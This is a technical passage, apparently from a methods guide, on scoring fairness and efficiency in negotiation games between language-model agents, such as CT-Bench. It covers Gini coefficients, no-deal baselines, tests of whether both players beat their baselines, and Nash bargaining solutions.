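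G and Jain's index sometimes disagreed in the fishery experiments. Danassis and colleagues compared agents that could see an arbitrary repeating signal, similar to a date, with agents that could not. The signal allowed agents to take turns fishing. For pairs in the scarcest setting, average G was lower with the signal (0.0055 against 0.0058), which suggests more equal catches, but average Jain's index was also lower (0.99973 against 0.99984), which suggests less equal ones. In a setting with more fish, both averages were higher with the signal, so the measures disagreed again. None of these differences was statistically significant, so by either measure the signal had no detectable effect on fairness between pairs. If the differences were larger, the choice of measure could determine which condition a paper reports as fairer.

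### Zero, negative and shifted rewards

The formula is undefined when both players score 0, because it becomes 0/0. In CT-Bench this happens on a Mutually Dependent board whenever the players make no deal. Researchers usually handle this in one of three ways.

- *Score it 0.* The rewards are equal, so this seems natural, and Brewer's package does it. It also gives a complete failure the best possible score, which lowers the average Gini coefficient of a pair that often fails together.
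- *Drop the game.* The R code divides by the sum of the rewards and so returns an undefined value, which an analyst may then leave out. The average then covers only the games in which somebody scored, and two models may end up with averages over different boards.
- *Add a small constant to the denominator.* Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, add one to the mean. For (0, 0) the numerator is still 0, so the result is the same as scoring it 0.

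The added constant also lowers the coefficient in every other unequal game. The effect is negligible when rewards are around 70, but if the mean reward is no larger than the constant, G is at most half its proper value.

Even when the Gini coefficient can be calculated, small differences in reward can change it greatly if the total is close to zero. Oin and colleagues simulated 50 individuals on a network who contributed to shared pools and got resources back. When each pool was divided equally, they stopped contributing and resources fell almost to nothing on all four kinds of network. The Gini coefficient then approached 0 on three of them, but came close to 1 on the fourth, because a very small number of individuals held what little was left. In a two-player game, changing the rewards from (1, 1) to (1, 0) removes a single point but raises G from 0 to 0.5.

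Negative rewards cause a different problem. If a game ends (10, −5), the gap is 15 and the sum is 5, so G = 15/(2 × 5) = 1.5, three times the maximum for non-negative rewards. G is 9.5 at (10, −9), undefined at (10, −10) because the formula divides by zero, and −2.5 at (10, −15). The coefficient measures the gap relative to the total, which is not a useful comparison when gains and losses cancel out.

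Whether this can happen depends on the rules of the game. Wyse and colleagues capped Prog-Points transfers at 20 points, the bonus for reaching the goal, so that no reward in CT-Bench could fall below zero. Rewards are never negative in Perolat and colleagues' game either, because players hit by the beam lose time but no points. But agents in Wei and colleagues' experiments could punish each other, and each time the punisher lost 1 point and the victim lost 50. Early in training they did this so often that their total rewards were negative. Two agents with rewards of −1 and −50 would have an equality score of 1 + 49/51 = 1.96, above the intended maximum of 1.

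Adding a constant to all rewards can remove negative values, but the coefficient then depends on the constant. Adding 5 to each side of (10, −5) gives (15, 0) and a coefficient of 0.5, while adding 10 gives (20, 5) and 0.3. The same problem occurs when no reward is negative. If both players in a (70, 0) game also received 100 points for taking part, the rewards would be (170, 100) and G would drop from 0.5 to 70/540 = 0.13, even though the gap would still be 70 points and neither player would have behaved differently.

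The Gini coefficient requires a meaningful zero, such as having no income in a study of incomes. In a game, the designer chooses what counts as zero, and giving both players a flat bonus or a starting balance can make any division look fair. In such games it is safer to report the gap in points as well, since adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change it.

Subtracting each player's no-interaction baseline also shifts the zero point, usually by a different amount for each player. On an Asymmetric board, where the baselines are 70 and 0, the rewards (80, 60) become gains of 10 and 60. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.07 to 50/140 = 0.36, and the player with the larger reward has the smaller gain. Both values are valid. The first measures inequality in the players' total rewards, and the second measures inequality in their gains from interacting.

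### The levelling-down objection

Even with well-behaved rewards, the coefficient does not measure the total reward. It is 0 for both (5, 5) and (70, 70), and it is lower for (5, 5) than for (80, 60), although both players would much prefer (80, 60). Multiplying the total by an equality score is one way to separate these cases.

Philosophers call the general form of this complaint the *levelling-down objection*. Suppose a game ends (70, 20), and the richer player then loses 50 points that nobody else receives. The rewards are now (20, 20), and the Gini coefficient has fallen from 0.28 to 0, even though no one is better off. Anyone who holds that inequality is bad in itself seems forced to call this an improvement in at least one respect. Critics find that absurd and conclude that equality has no value of its own.

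Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. The change makes the outcome more equal but removes 50 points, and that loss can easily outweigh the gain in equality. An egalitarian can therefore prefer (70, 20) overall and still regard its inequality as a flaw.

Critics answer that they see no way in which (20, 20) is better, because it is better for no one. The dispute is then about whether an outcome can be better in some way without being better for anybody. Many people seem to accept that it can when it comes to justice. For example, they think it good that a thief doesn't get to enjoy the money, even if no victim will ever get it back. Others give up equality as a goal and care instead about how well the worse-off player does. On their view nothing has improved, because the poorer player has 20 points both before and after the loss.

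Someone who uses the Gini coefficient only to describe a division doesn't have to settle this question. The objection matters when a researcher ranks agents or methods by the coefficient alone. In the simulations by Oin and colleagues, cooperation collapsed under equal division on most networks, leaving a Gini coefficient near 0 because, in their words, "everyone is equally poor". On one of those networks, an allocation rule that they trained by trial and error kept nearly everyone cooperating over 200 rounds, with a coefficient of about 0.3. Ranking by the coefficient alone would put equal division above the trained rule.

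Wei and colleagues found a milder case with two agents. Of the four methods compared, training each agent only on its own reward produced the most equal harvests, with an equality score of 0.99, but each pair collected only 0.49 apples per time step together. Pairs trained to value both the other agent's reward and an even division scored 0.96 and collected 0.72. Although their division was slightly less equal, the worse-off agent got about 0.35 apples per step, compared with 0.24 in the pairs trained only on their own rewards.

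## Computing the no-interaction baseline and testing whether both players beat it

On an Asymmetric board of CT-Bench, a game that ends (70, 70) has the maximum joint reward and a Gini coefficient of 0, even though only P-Blue gained from the interaction. Comparing each player's reward with their no-interaction baseline reveals this one-sided gain.

### Solo play on the three types of board

Wyse and colleagues compute the baseline from the board and the starting chips, without running a model. For each player, the steps are:

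1. List the routes to the goal that the player can pay for with its own starting chips.
2. If there are none, the baseline is 0.
3. Otherwise, take the shortest of these routes. If it has m moves, the baseline is 20 + 5 × (16 − m).

A six-move route gives 70, so the baselines (b1, b2) are (70, 70) on Independent boards, (0, 0) on Mutually Dependent boards and (70, 0) on Asymmetric boards.

The published formula differs from these steps only in that it subtracts the length of the shortest route on the board, even if the player can't pay for it. If the only route a player can pay for takes eight moves, the player's best solo score is 60, but the formula gives 70. A player who finishes with 65 points has then gained 5 from the interaction but still fails the test.

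This ambiguity doesn't affect the published results, because the case cannot arise on a 4 × 4 board. An eight-move route includes one step away from the goal, for example to the left. Such a detour is necessary only if the route goes down at least two rows before that step and at least two rows after it. Otherwise two tiles on the route touch, and the player can step directly from one to the other. The detour therefore needs five rows, and longer detours need at least as much room. On a board with five rows and three columns, the shortest route still takes six moves, but the only route a player has the resources to complete could take eight: right, down twice, left, down twice and right twice. The CT-Bench code allows other board sizes, so anyone who changes the size should use the length of the route the player has the resources to complete.

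### Strict gains, ordinary dominance and margins

The both-beat-baseline test is 1 if r1 > b1 and r2 > b2, and 0 otherwise. Wyse and colleagues describe a pass as an outcome that Pareto-dominates the baseline, but the formula requires strict dominance. The even swap that ends at (70, 70) would also pass under ordinary dominance.

Negotiation studies differ on whether a deal is acceptable to a party when it is only as good as no deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on exercises from business-school courses and counts an agreement as mutually acceptable only if both sides strictly prefer it to walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) also accepts a price exactly at a party's limit.

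The strict version fits CT-Bench because each agent is instructed to cooperate only if it will strictly benefit. An agent that refuses an even swap on an Asymmetric board has followed its instructions, even though its partner scores 70 points fewer as a result. Ordinary dominance is better for testing whether the interaction helped at least one player and harmed neither.

A third option is to require each player to beat its baseline by at least a fixed margin. Without a points contract, CT-Bench rewards change in steps of 5, so a strict pass already means a gain of at least 5, and any smaller margin makes no difference. A Prog-Points contract can transfer single points. If P-Blue gives P-Red 6 points for help with one red tile, P-Red finishes with 70 − 5 + 6 = 71 and passes by one point. A margin of more than one point would exclude such cases. A margin makes sense when negotiating uses resources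 that the score leaves out, such as computing time, or when the baseline is an estimate. The drawback is that the researcher has to choose the margin, usually with no guidance from the rules of the game.

### What the test adds on each type of board

No game on an Independent board can pass. Each player would need more than 70 points, or more than 140 together, but two players who both arrive can score at most 140 together. If only one arrives, the other has at most the 20 points that a contract can transfer. Even a perfect game therefore fails on these boards, so the average over all 80 boards cannot exceed 60/80 = 0.75.

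On a Mutually Dependent board, both baselines are 0 and reaching the goal is worth at least 20 points, so without a points contract the test gives the same result as Both Finished. With a Prog-Points contract the results can differ, because a player who never reaches the goal can still receive points from one who does. Wyse and colleagues leave these boards out of the figures they report for the test because the results there closely follow normalised joint reward.

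The test adds new information only on Asymmetric boards. P-Blue passes with any reward above 0, so the result usually depends on P-Red. For example, the deal that ends (60, 80) fails even though its joint reward is the maximum.

### Checking that a pass is possible

Failing the test on a board is evidence about the agents only if some way of playing could pass it there. In direct trading, passing play is easy to construct, since P-Red only has to receive more chips than it gives. Pay-for-Partner mode needs more care because no chips change hands. The following calculation uses the published rules.

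Suppose P-Red takes a six-move route. P-Blue pays for k of P-Red's moves, and P-Red pays for c of P-Blue's. P-Red then spends 6 − k + c chips and scores

20 + 5 × (16 − 6 + k − c) = 70 + 5 × (k − c).

This is above 70 only if k is at least c + 1, so P-Blue, the weaker player, must pay for at least one more move than it receives. P-Blue needs at least one red tile, so it must pay for at least two of P-Red's moves.

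P-Blue has no red chips, so apart from the green goal tile it can supply chips only for moves onto blue tiles. The route P-Red can complete with its own chips has no blue tiles. To gain, P-Red has to leave that route for one it could not complete alone. We can check in three steps whether a board allows this.

1. Find the route to the goal with the fewest red tiles. That number is the smallest possible c.
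2. Among the 20 six-move routes, find the one with the most blue tiles. That number is k.
3. If k is greater than c, the board allows a pass.

Every Asymmetric board in CT-Bench meets this condition, because c is never more than 2 and k is never less than 3.

For P-Blue to need three red chips, the red tiles would have to form three separate barriers between the start and the goal. The two smallest barriers, one next to the start and one next to the goal, have two tiles each, and a third needs at least three. Together these use all seven red tiles and leave none on the long diagonal from bottom left to top right. P-Red's red route has to cross that diagonal, so the board would not be Asymmetric.

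Suppose that no six-move route crossed three blue tiles. We could then split the seven blue tiles into two groups: those that no other blue tile can precede on such a route, and the rest. No two tiles in the same group could share a route. A set of tiles with this property has at most four tiles, and the only such set with four is the whole long diagonal. One of the two groups must have at least four tiles, so the diagonal would be entirely blue, and P-Red could not cross it alone.

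A pass is therefore always possible but takes some planning. If both players take six moves, with P-Red paying for one of P-Blue's and P-Blue paying for two of P-Red's, they can finish with 75 and 65. But the best route the instructions give P-Red is the all-red one. On that route, P-Blue could pay for at most the goal tile, which would only offset the red tile P-Blue needs. An agent that keeps to the suggested route cannot pass without a points contract. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models may overlook such gains because they would have to work out a contract and the new route it opens at the same time. Without contracts, no model passed on any Asymmetric board in this mode.

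### The share of the available gain

The test gives a yes or a no. To measure how much the pair gained, we can subtract the baselines from both parts of normalised joint reward. With B = b1 + b2, the share of the available gain is

(R − B) / (R_max − B).

An Asymmetric game with no deal still scores 0.5 on normalised joint reward, but its share of the available gain is (70 − 70)/(140 − 70) = 0. The table shows how the measures relate on each type of board.

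| Board type | Baselines | Both-beat-baseline test | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | (70, 70) | Always 0 | Undefined, since R_max − B = 0 |
| Mutually Dependent | (0, 0) | Same as Both Finished, unless players transfer points | Same as R/R_max |
| Asymmetric | (70, 0) | 1 if P-Red has more than 70 and P-Blue more than 0 | 2 × R/R_max − 1 |

The share is best left blank on Independent boards because there is no gain to capture. A score of 0 would penalise pairs for missing a gain that did not exist, and a score of 1 would credit them for capturing it.

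The share can be negative. If P-Red takes two unnecessary moves on an Asymmetric board and P-Blue gets stuck, the game ends (60, 0) and the share is −10/70 = −0.14. In direct trading, the share can also exceed 1, for the same reason that normalised joint reward can.

A high share does not guarantee that both players gained, so the two measures are most useful together. At (60, 80) the share is 1, though P-Red scored 10 points below its baseline. At (75, 45), where P-Blue took four unnecessary moves, both players beat their baselines but the share is only 50/70 = 0.71.

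Zhu and colleagues use the same ratio under the name *normalised total pie*. They add up how much more each side gets than it would by walking away, then divide that sum by the largest possible sum. In a job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of business students scored 0.874 on average, while two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.960 and two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.754.

Such figures can look impressive partly because almost any acceptable deal captures most of the gain. In the negotiations between language-model agents in *Mind or Message?* (2026), the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available, while a random deal acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1%. The agents therefore beat chance by only 3.6 percentage points. The average acceptable deal can serve as a second reference point, to separate the benefit of reaching any deal from the benefit of choosing a good one.

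### Other baselines

CT-Bench computes its baseline from the best possible solo play. An alternative is to measure the baseline by having the same model play each board alone. Suppose the computed baseline is 70, and a model scores 60 alone and 65 with a partner. It has gained 5 points over its own solo play but is still 5 points short of the computed baseline. The measured baseline is better for judging whether the interaction helped this agent, while the computed one is better for judging whether the agent served its user well, because a competent agent could have scored 70 for the user without a partner. The measured baseline also varies from run to run and is easier for a poor player to beat.

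In some games, the no-interaction baseline is the value of a player's starting endowment. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each of three players ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players took turns proposing a total of nine swaps. A player who traded nothing kept its starting chips, so Qian and colleagues measured each player's gain relative to the value of those chips.

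They also computed the maximum differently from CT-Bench. Their program searched for the distribution of chips with the highest total value that left no player worse off than at the start. In the version with three colours, which 72 of the 216 human participants played, the humans captured 59% of the possible gain and the better language-model agents captured 62%. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Qian and colleagues also programmed agents specifically for the game. These agents updated their estimates of the other players' values after every response, and captured 74–80% of the possible gain across the three versions.

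Humans and GPT-4o earned similar totals but behaved differently. Humans proposed trades that looked fairer but were rejected more often, while GPT-4o made cautious offers that other copies of the model usually accepted. Qian and colleagues set a minimum of zero on each player's payout, so the payouts alone would not show whether a player had traded at a loss.

The condition on the maximum would only partly solve the problem of totals above 140 in CT-Bench. It would rule out these totals on Independent boards, because each player must keep at least 70. On the other boards, P-Blue's baseline is 0, so a deal that ends (145, 0) leaves nobody worse off and would still count unless both players had to beat their baselines.

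An endowment baseline would also be misleading in CT-Bench. A player who keeps all sixteen chips and never moves scores 0, not the 80 points the chips seem to be worth at 5 points each. The endowment works as a baseline only when players can keep its value by doing nothing.

The *no-deal payoff* is what a player receives if negotiations fail. It equals the no-interaction baseline when the players cannot affect each other without a deal, as in CT-Bench. If two groups fish the same lake, each can reduce the other's catch even without an agreement, so the no-deal payoff differs from the no-interaction baseline. Talks can also fail in more than one way. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain in which either side could opt out, with uncertain results, while the status quo took effect if the deadline passed. Researchers who use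 the no-deal payoff as a baseline for such a game have to specify which of these outcomes they assume.

Finally, a researcher can use the *equilibrium of the game without a cooperation mechanism*, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This is the natural choice for the prisoner's dilemma, which has no solo version because each player's payoff always depends on the other's move. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs in their four games so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs are 1 and 2 before rescaling, so a lone defector's 3 becomes 2 and the cooperator's 0 becomes −1.

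On this scale the models averaged 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly and 0.80 when they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can use contracts, or a mediator that plays on their behalf, to sustain any outcome that is strictly better for every player than the original equilibrium. They can also sustain it through repeated play if the game is likely enough to continue. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so these mechanisms make the better outcome possible but don't guarantee it.

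For CT-Bench, the equilibrium baseline depends on the mode of exchange. Kraus reports that in a version of Colored Trails where players could break agreements, rational players would not keep them. By the same reasoning, rational players in Pay-for-Partner without a contract would expect nothing from each other's promises and end up at the no-interaction baseline. Direct swaps take effect at once, so rational players would trade, and the equilibrium would usually be above that baseline. The equilibrium also assumes rational players, and real ones may behave differently. When Kraus and colleagues had a program play the equilibrium strategy against people, the program usually failed to reach its goal.

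### Disagreement points and outside options

In the bargaining theory founded by the mathematician John Nash, this kind of baseline is called the *disagreement point*. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a two-player bargaining problem in the standard way, as the payoffs the players could agree on and the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. Theorists often subtract the disagreement payoffs from the possible agreement payoffs, so that disagreement is worth 0 to each player. This is the same step as computing gains from interaction. Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, so changing the disagreement point can change the solution.

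The choice of disagreement point is open to dispute. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) compares the equilibrium without cooperation to the *threat point*. Players can strengthen their bargaining position by choosing in advance what they would do if negotiation failed, and the threat point is the outcome of those choices. Bargaining from the threat point can lead to outcomes worse than an equilibrium. The distinction has little effect in CT-Bench, where the worst a player can do to its partner is withhold help. It would matter in the apple-gathering games where agents can fire a beam at each other.

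A player's *outside option* is what it can obtain by leaving the negotiation, and P-Red's on an Asymmetric board is worth 70 points. How much this should improve P-Red's deal depends on the theory. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes that the main bargaining solutions share a property called disagreement point monotonicity. If a player's disagreement payoff rises, the result improves for that player or stays the same.

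Under the *outside option principle* of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, an outside option affects the bargain only if the threat to use it is credible. Suppose that P-Red and P-Blue would split 140 points evenly if they had no outside options. P-Red would get 70, the same as by leaving, so its threat to leave is not credible. On this view, (70, 70) is a reasonable result of bargaining, even though it fails the strict test.

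Bargaining strength also depends on information, because a partner who cannot check a player's claim to have a good alternative has little reason to give way. Wyse and colleagues tested something close to this with two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiating Prog-Points contracts on Asymmetric boards. P-Red was promised 12.9 more points than it offered when both agents could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 more when neither could. P-Red's baseline was 70 in both conditions, but it gave P-Red a stronger bargaining position when P-Blue's dependence was visible.

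### Deals worse than walking away

A sensible agent should refuse any deal that leaves it below its baseline, but several studies from 2026 found that language models sometimes accept such deals. The clearest test is to include cases in which no deal can benefit both sides. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in price negotiations by setting the seller's minimum above the buyer's maximum, and it counts every agreement in those cases as a failure to walk away.

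Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides. The instructions told each agent to check every deal against its price limit. When an acceptable price existed, each model broke its limit in fewer than 1% of negotiations. When none existed, sellers accepted a loss in 0% (OpenAI's o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of cases on average. With o3 as the buyer, however, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. When o3 played itself, the seller never accepted a loss. A model's rate of bad deals therefore depends partly on its opponent, and self-play can miss the problem.

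Weaker models accept such deals more often. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the least capable of three tiers of models agreed to a loss for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the most capable. Wyse and colleagues found a similar weakness on CT-Bench when they counted trades that brought no benefit to a player who could reach the goal alone. The two LLaMA models made far more of these trades than the other models did.

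The most extreme rates come from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026). Five agents negotiated over a project, each with a private minimum score below which it should reject a deal, and one had the secret goal of making the talks fail. A deal needed four of the five votes. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, agents running on GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but 67.8% of those agreements were invalid because agents had accepted less than their minimum. With reasoning switched on, they reached agreement in 95.5% of games, and 14.7% of those agreements were invalid.

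Multiplying the agreement rate by the fraction of agreements that were valid gives the share of games that ended in a valid agreement, which was 99.5% × 0.322 = 32% without reasoning and 95.5% × 0.853 = 81% with it. Grok-4.1-Fast also agreed more often without reasoning (66.5% against 41.5%), but 45.9% of those agreements were invalid, compared with none when reasoning was on. Valid agreements therefore made up 36% of its games without reasoning and 41.5% with it. Judging by the agreement rate alone would have led to choosing the wrong setting for both models.

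## Reading the three measures together on one board

Suppose that P-Red and P-Blue can trade chips directly on an Asymmetric board where P-Blue needs one red chip. If they make no deal, the game ends (70, 0), which matches their baselines. The table compares this outcome with four others. The trades are invented examples, and the figures follow from the published scoring rule.

| Rewards (P-Red, P-Blue) | Normalised joint reward | Gini coefficient | Both beat baseline? | Gains from interaction |
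|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | (0, 0) |
| (70, 70) | 1.00 | 0 | No | (0, 70) |
| (75, 65) | 1.00 | 0.036 | Yes | (5, 65) |
| (105, 35) | 1.00 | 0.25 | Yes | (35, 35) |
| (85, 35) | 0.86 | 0.21 | Yes | (15, 35) |

If P-Red trades one red chip for k blue ones and both players take shortest routes, P-Red finishes with 9 + k chips and 65 + 5k points. P-Blue gets the remaining 75 − 5k of the 140 points. Each extra blue chip P-Red receives therefore moves 5 points from P-Blue to P-Red.

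- (70, 0): The players make no deal. The Gini coefficient is at its maximum, but the inequality comes from the layout of the board and not from anything P-Red did to P-Blue.
- (70, 70): P-Red sells the red chip for one blue chip. The total doubles, and P-Blue gets the whole increase.
- (75, 65): The price is two blue chips. The result is almost even, and P-Red gains 5 points.
- (105, 35): The price is eight blue chips. Each player finishes 35 points above its baseline.
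- (85, 35): The price is four blue chips, and P-Blue then takes four unnecessary moves, which cost it 20 points. Both players still gain.

The last two rows show why the Gini coefficient should be read together with the joint reward. P-Blue has 35 points in both games, and P-Red has 20 fewer in the wasteful game, so (105, 35) dominates (85, 35). The wasteful game still has the lower Gini coefficient.

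### Why an even split fails the baseline test

When the total on this board is 140 and P-Red has gained g points, the rewards are 70 + g and 70 − g. The gap is 2g, so the Gini coefficient is 2g/(2 × 140) = g/140, which is 0 when P-Red gained nothing.

A smaller total doesn't help, because an even split of fewer than 140 points leaves P-Red below 70. No outcome can therefore be perfectly equal and also pass the both-beat-baseline test. Without a points contract, P-Red needs at least 75 points to pass, which leaves at most 65 for P-Blue if both arrive. The most equal passing outcome is (75, 65), with a Gini coefficient of 10/280 = 0.036. A Prog-Points contract that moves a single point could lower this to 2/280 = 0.007, at (71, 69), but not to 0.

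The coefficient also doesn't show which player has more. It is 0.07 for both (80, 60) and (60, 80), and both scores have the full total. Only the baseline test distinguishes the game in which P-Red gained 10 points from the one in which it lost 10.

The conflict arises because P-Red's baseline is exactly half of the maximum joint reward. If P-Red's only solo route took eight moves, which is possible on larger boards, its baseline would be 60. An even split of (70, 70) would then pass, with gains of 10 and 70. With a baseline above 70, an even split would leave P-Red worse off than no deal. Anyone adapting the measures to another game can check for this problem by comparing each agent's baseline with half the maximum joint reward.

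The same conflict affects how we judge the agents in CT-Bench. The one-for-one swap doesn't benefit P-Red, so Wyse and colleagues count it as a bad trade, yet it takes the pair from (70, 0) to the best possible Gini coefficient. The two LLaMA models, which made the most trades of this kind, also had the lowest average Gini coefficients in direct trading without contracts (0.10 each). Some of their apparent fairness may come from stronger players giving chips away. That can't fully explain LLaMA Maverick's result, because it also passed the baseline test most often, on 42% of Asymmetric boards compared with an average of 20% for all six models.

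Contracts in Pay-for-Partner mode show a similar pattern. On Asymmetric boards, 49% of Prog-Trading contracts had each player pay for the same number of tiles. P-Red could not gain from these contracts, because it gains only if it receives more moves than it pays for. Across all Prog-Trading contracts, P-Blue's average reward on these boards was 68% higher than without contracts, while P-Red's did not change significantly.

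### Nash's bargaining solution

The baseline test accepts both (75, 65) and (105, 35), although P-Red's gain is seven times larger in the second. Bargaining theory offers a way to choose between them. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should each expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He measured payoffs as gains over no cooperation and required the solution to meet four conditions:

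- No available outcome is better for both people.
- If the two people's positions are identical, they gain equally.
- Multiplying one person's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which outcome is the solution.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. To prove this, Nash rescaled each person's payoffs so that this outcome became (1, 1). No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2. Nash allowed the two people to agree on lotteries, so if a pair did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) could give expected gains with a product above 1, the maximum. All available outcomes therefore fit into a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where gains add up to 2. If every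 outcome in the square were available, the first two conditions would require choosing (1, 1). Removing the outcomes that aren't available leaves (1, 1) in place, so by the fourth condition it is also the solution of the original problem.

On our board, the players can gain 70 points together. If P-Red gains g, P-Blue gains 70 − g, and the product is

g × (70 − g) = 1,225 − (g − 35)².

This is largest when g = 35, so the solution is (105, 35). The players reach it when P-Blue trades eight blue chips for one of P-Red's red chips. P-Red then has 16 − 1 + 8 = 23 chips, spends six and scores 20 + 5 × 17 = 105. P-Blue has 16 + 1 − 8 = 9 chips, spends six and scores 20 + 5 × 3 = 35. After the trade, P-Blue still has six blue chips, enough for the four blue tiles on its route.

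Nash pointed out that when two people can measure their gains in money and pay each other, the solution gives them the same profit. The gains are equal here because points play the role of money, since a chip is worth the same to both players. Without a common currency, the gains can differ. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book, a ball and a pen. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains gives Bill 12 units and Jack 5, but there is no fixed exchange rate between Bill's units of satisfaction and Jack's.

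The assumption that players can agree to a lottery over outcomes fits CT-Bench poorly. If they could use a lottery to decide who gets nearly all the chips, the totals of 145 described earlier would become useful to both. A suitably weighted lottery between (145, 0) and (0, 145) would give them expected rewards of 107.5 and 37.5, a gain of 37.5 each. The game has no such lottery, so (105, 35) is the best they can do.

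Some AI researchers use the product itself as a measure. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it the *Nash bargaining score* and defines it as the product of each player's payoff minus what that player gets without agreement. The score makes sense only when neither gain is negative, because two losses multiply to a positive number. If both players finish with 60 on an Independent board, each is 10 points worse off than without agreement, but the score is (−10) × (−10) = 100.

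### Equal totals or equal gains

The division (70, 70) gives the players equal total rewards, while (105, 35) gives them equal gains over their no-interaction baselines. On Mutually Dependent boards, equal rewards and equal gains are the same division because both baselines are 0. On one such board, an agent running on GPT-4.1 proposed that each player give the other 10 points, which it called fair because both were blocked without help. On an Asymmetric board, a player who appeals to fairness could mean either division.

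The case for equal gains starts from what the players produce together. P-Red can earn 70 points without P-Blue, so P-Blue seems to have no claim on them. The other 70 points exist only if both players agree, and both contribute equally to that agreement. Splitting those 70 points equally also gives both players a reason to make the deal, while final scores of (70, 70) give P-Red none.

Models of learning give some support to this view. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Vanderschraaf simulated agents that learn from repeated bargaining which division to expect. He concluded that such agents can come to see both equal shares and equal gains as natural solutions, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ.

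The main objection to equal gains is that they preserve a head start P-Red did nothing to earn, since it depends on where the red and blue tiles happened to fall. P-Red is 70 points ahead at (70, 0) and still 70 points ahead at (105, 35). The Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.25 only because the total has doubled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) calls such a lead a *threat advantage*, because the party for whom failing to agree is less bad can press for a better deal. The philosopher John Rawls denied that dividing goods according to threat advantage is a conception of justice at all.

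Supporters of equal totals can also ask what the players would choose before they knew their colours. Binmore (2007) discusses this device, which Rawls called the *veil of ignorance*. People behind the veil plan a society without knowing their own place in it, so a rule that abandons whoever comes last looks unattractive because they might be last. But a player with an even chance of being P-Red or P-Blue expects (105 + 35)/2 = 70 points under equal gains, and also 70 under equal totals. Only a player who dislikes risk, or cares most about the worst case, therefore has a reason to prefer equal totals.

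Defenders of equal gains reply that an agreement has to be worth making for everyone who joins it. If morality is a way for people to benefit from one another, they argue, its terms must offer something to the stronger party too. But although (70, 70) doesn't reward P-Red for helping, it doesn't leave P-Red worse off.

Switching to another standard bargaining solution doesn't settle the dispute. The objection is to measuring gains from the point of no agreement, and the two rivals that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares with Nash's solution also start there. The proportional solution divides gains in a fixed ratio, and the maximin proportionate gain solution also considers the most each party could have gained. In a game where failing to agree was less bad for one party, all three solutions gave that party more. On our board, if the players could divide the 70 points in any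 way they liked, all three would choose equal gains (taking a one-to-one ratio for the proportional solution).

A different tradition in bargaining theory, based on the outside option principle, does lead to (70, 70). Under this principle, P-Red's 70 points matter only if its threat to leave is credible. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that the principle predicted deals well compared with the usual practice of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. That practice, called *split-the-difference*, gives each side its outside option plus half of the remaining gain. The rival rule, *deal-me-out*, divides the total equally unless that would give one side less than its outside option, in which case that side gets exactly that amount.

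CT-Bench seems closer to the second rule, deal-me-out. If both players wait, the game ends after three turns with 0 points each. P-Red gets its 70 points by leaving the talks, not while they are deadlocked. Deal-me-out therefore gives (70, 70), and split-the-difference gives (105, 35). *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) tested versions of both rules on informal agreements between people, and a version of deal-me-out that allowed for temptation clearly predicted best. If agents bargained as these experiments suggest people do, many of their deals on Asymmetric boards would fail the strict baseline test.

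Whether a deal gives one player too much or too little can depend on whether fairness means equal totals or equal gains. Wyse and colleagues present the contract in which P-Blue promised 18 points as a success for aggressive bargaining. On shortest routes, as calculated earlier, it leads to (83, 57), a gain of 13 points for P-Red and 57 for P-Blue. P-Red took 13 points too many if the totals should be equal, but if the gains should be equal, it should have held out for 22 more, since it got less than a fifth of the surplus.

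Which standard of fairness fits depends on where the baselines come from. CT-Bench assigns tile colours at random, so equal totals are a reasonable standard. If P-Red's advantage came from its user's earlier work or investment, equal gains would be easier to defend. An agent that represents a user may also have no authority to give that advantage away, whether or not the user deserves it.

### Scores that multiply fairness by efficiency

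A single score would avoid having to read three numbers, but it also fixes an answer to the dispute. One common choice is to multiply the players' mean reward by an equality score, 1 − G. Let m be the smaller reward and M the larger. The mean is (m + M)/2, and

1 − G = 1 − (M − m)/(2(M + m)) = (3m + M)/(2(M + m)).

The product is (3m + M)/4, a weighted average in which a point for the poorer player counts three times as much as a point for the richer one.

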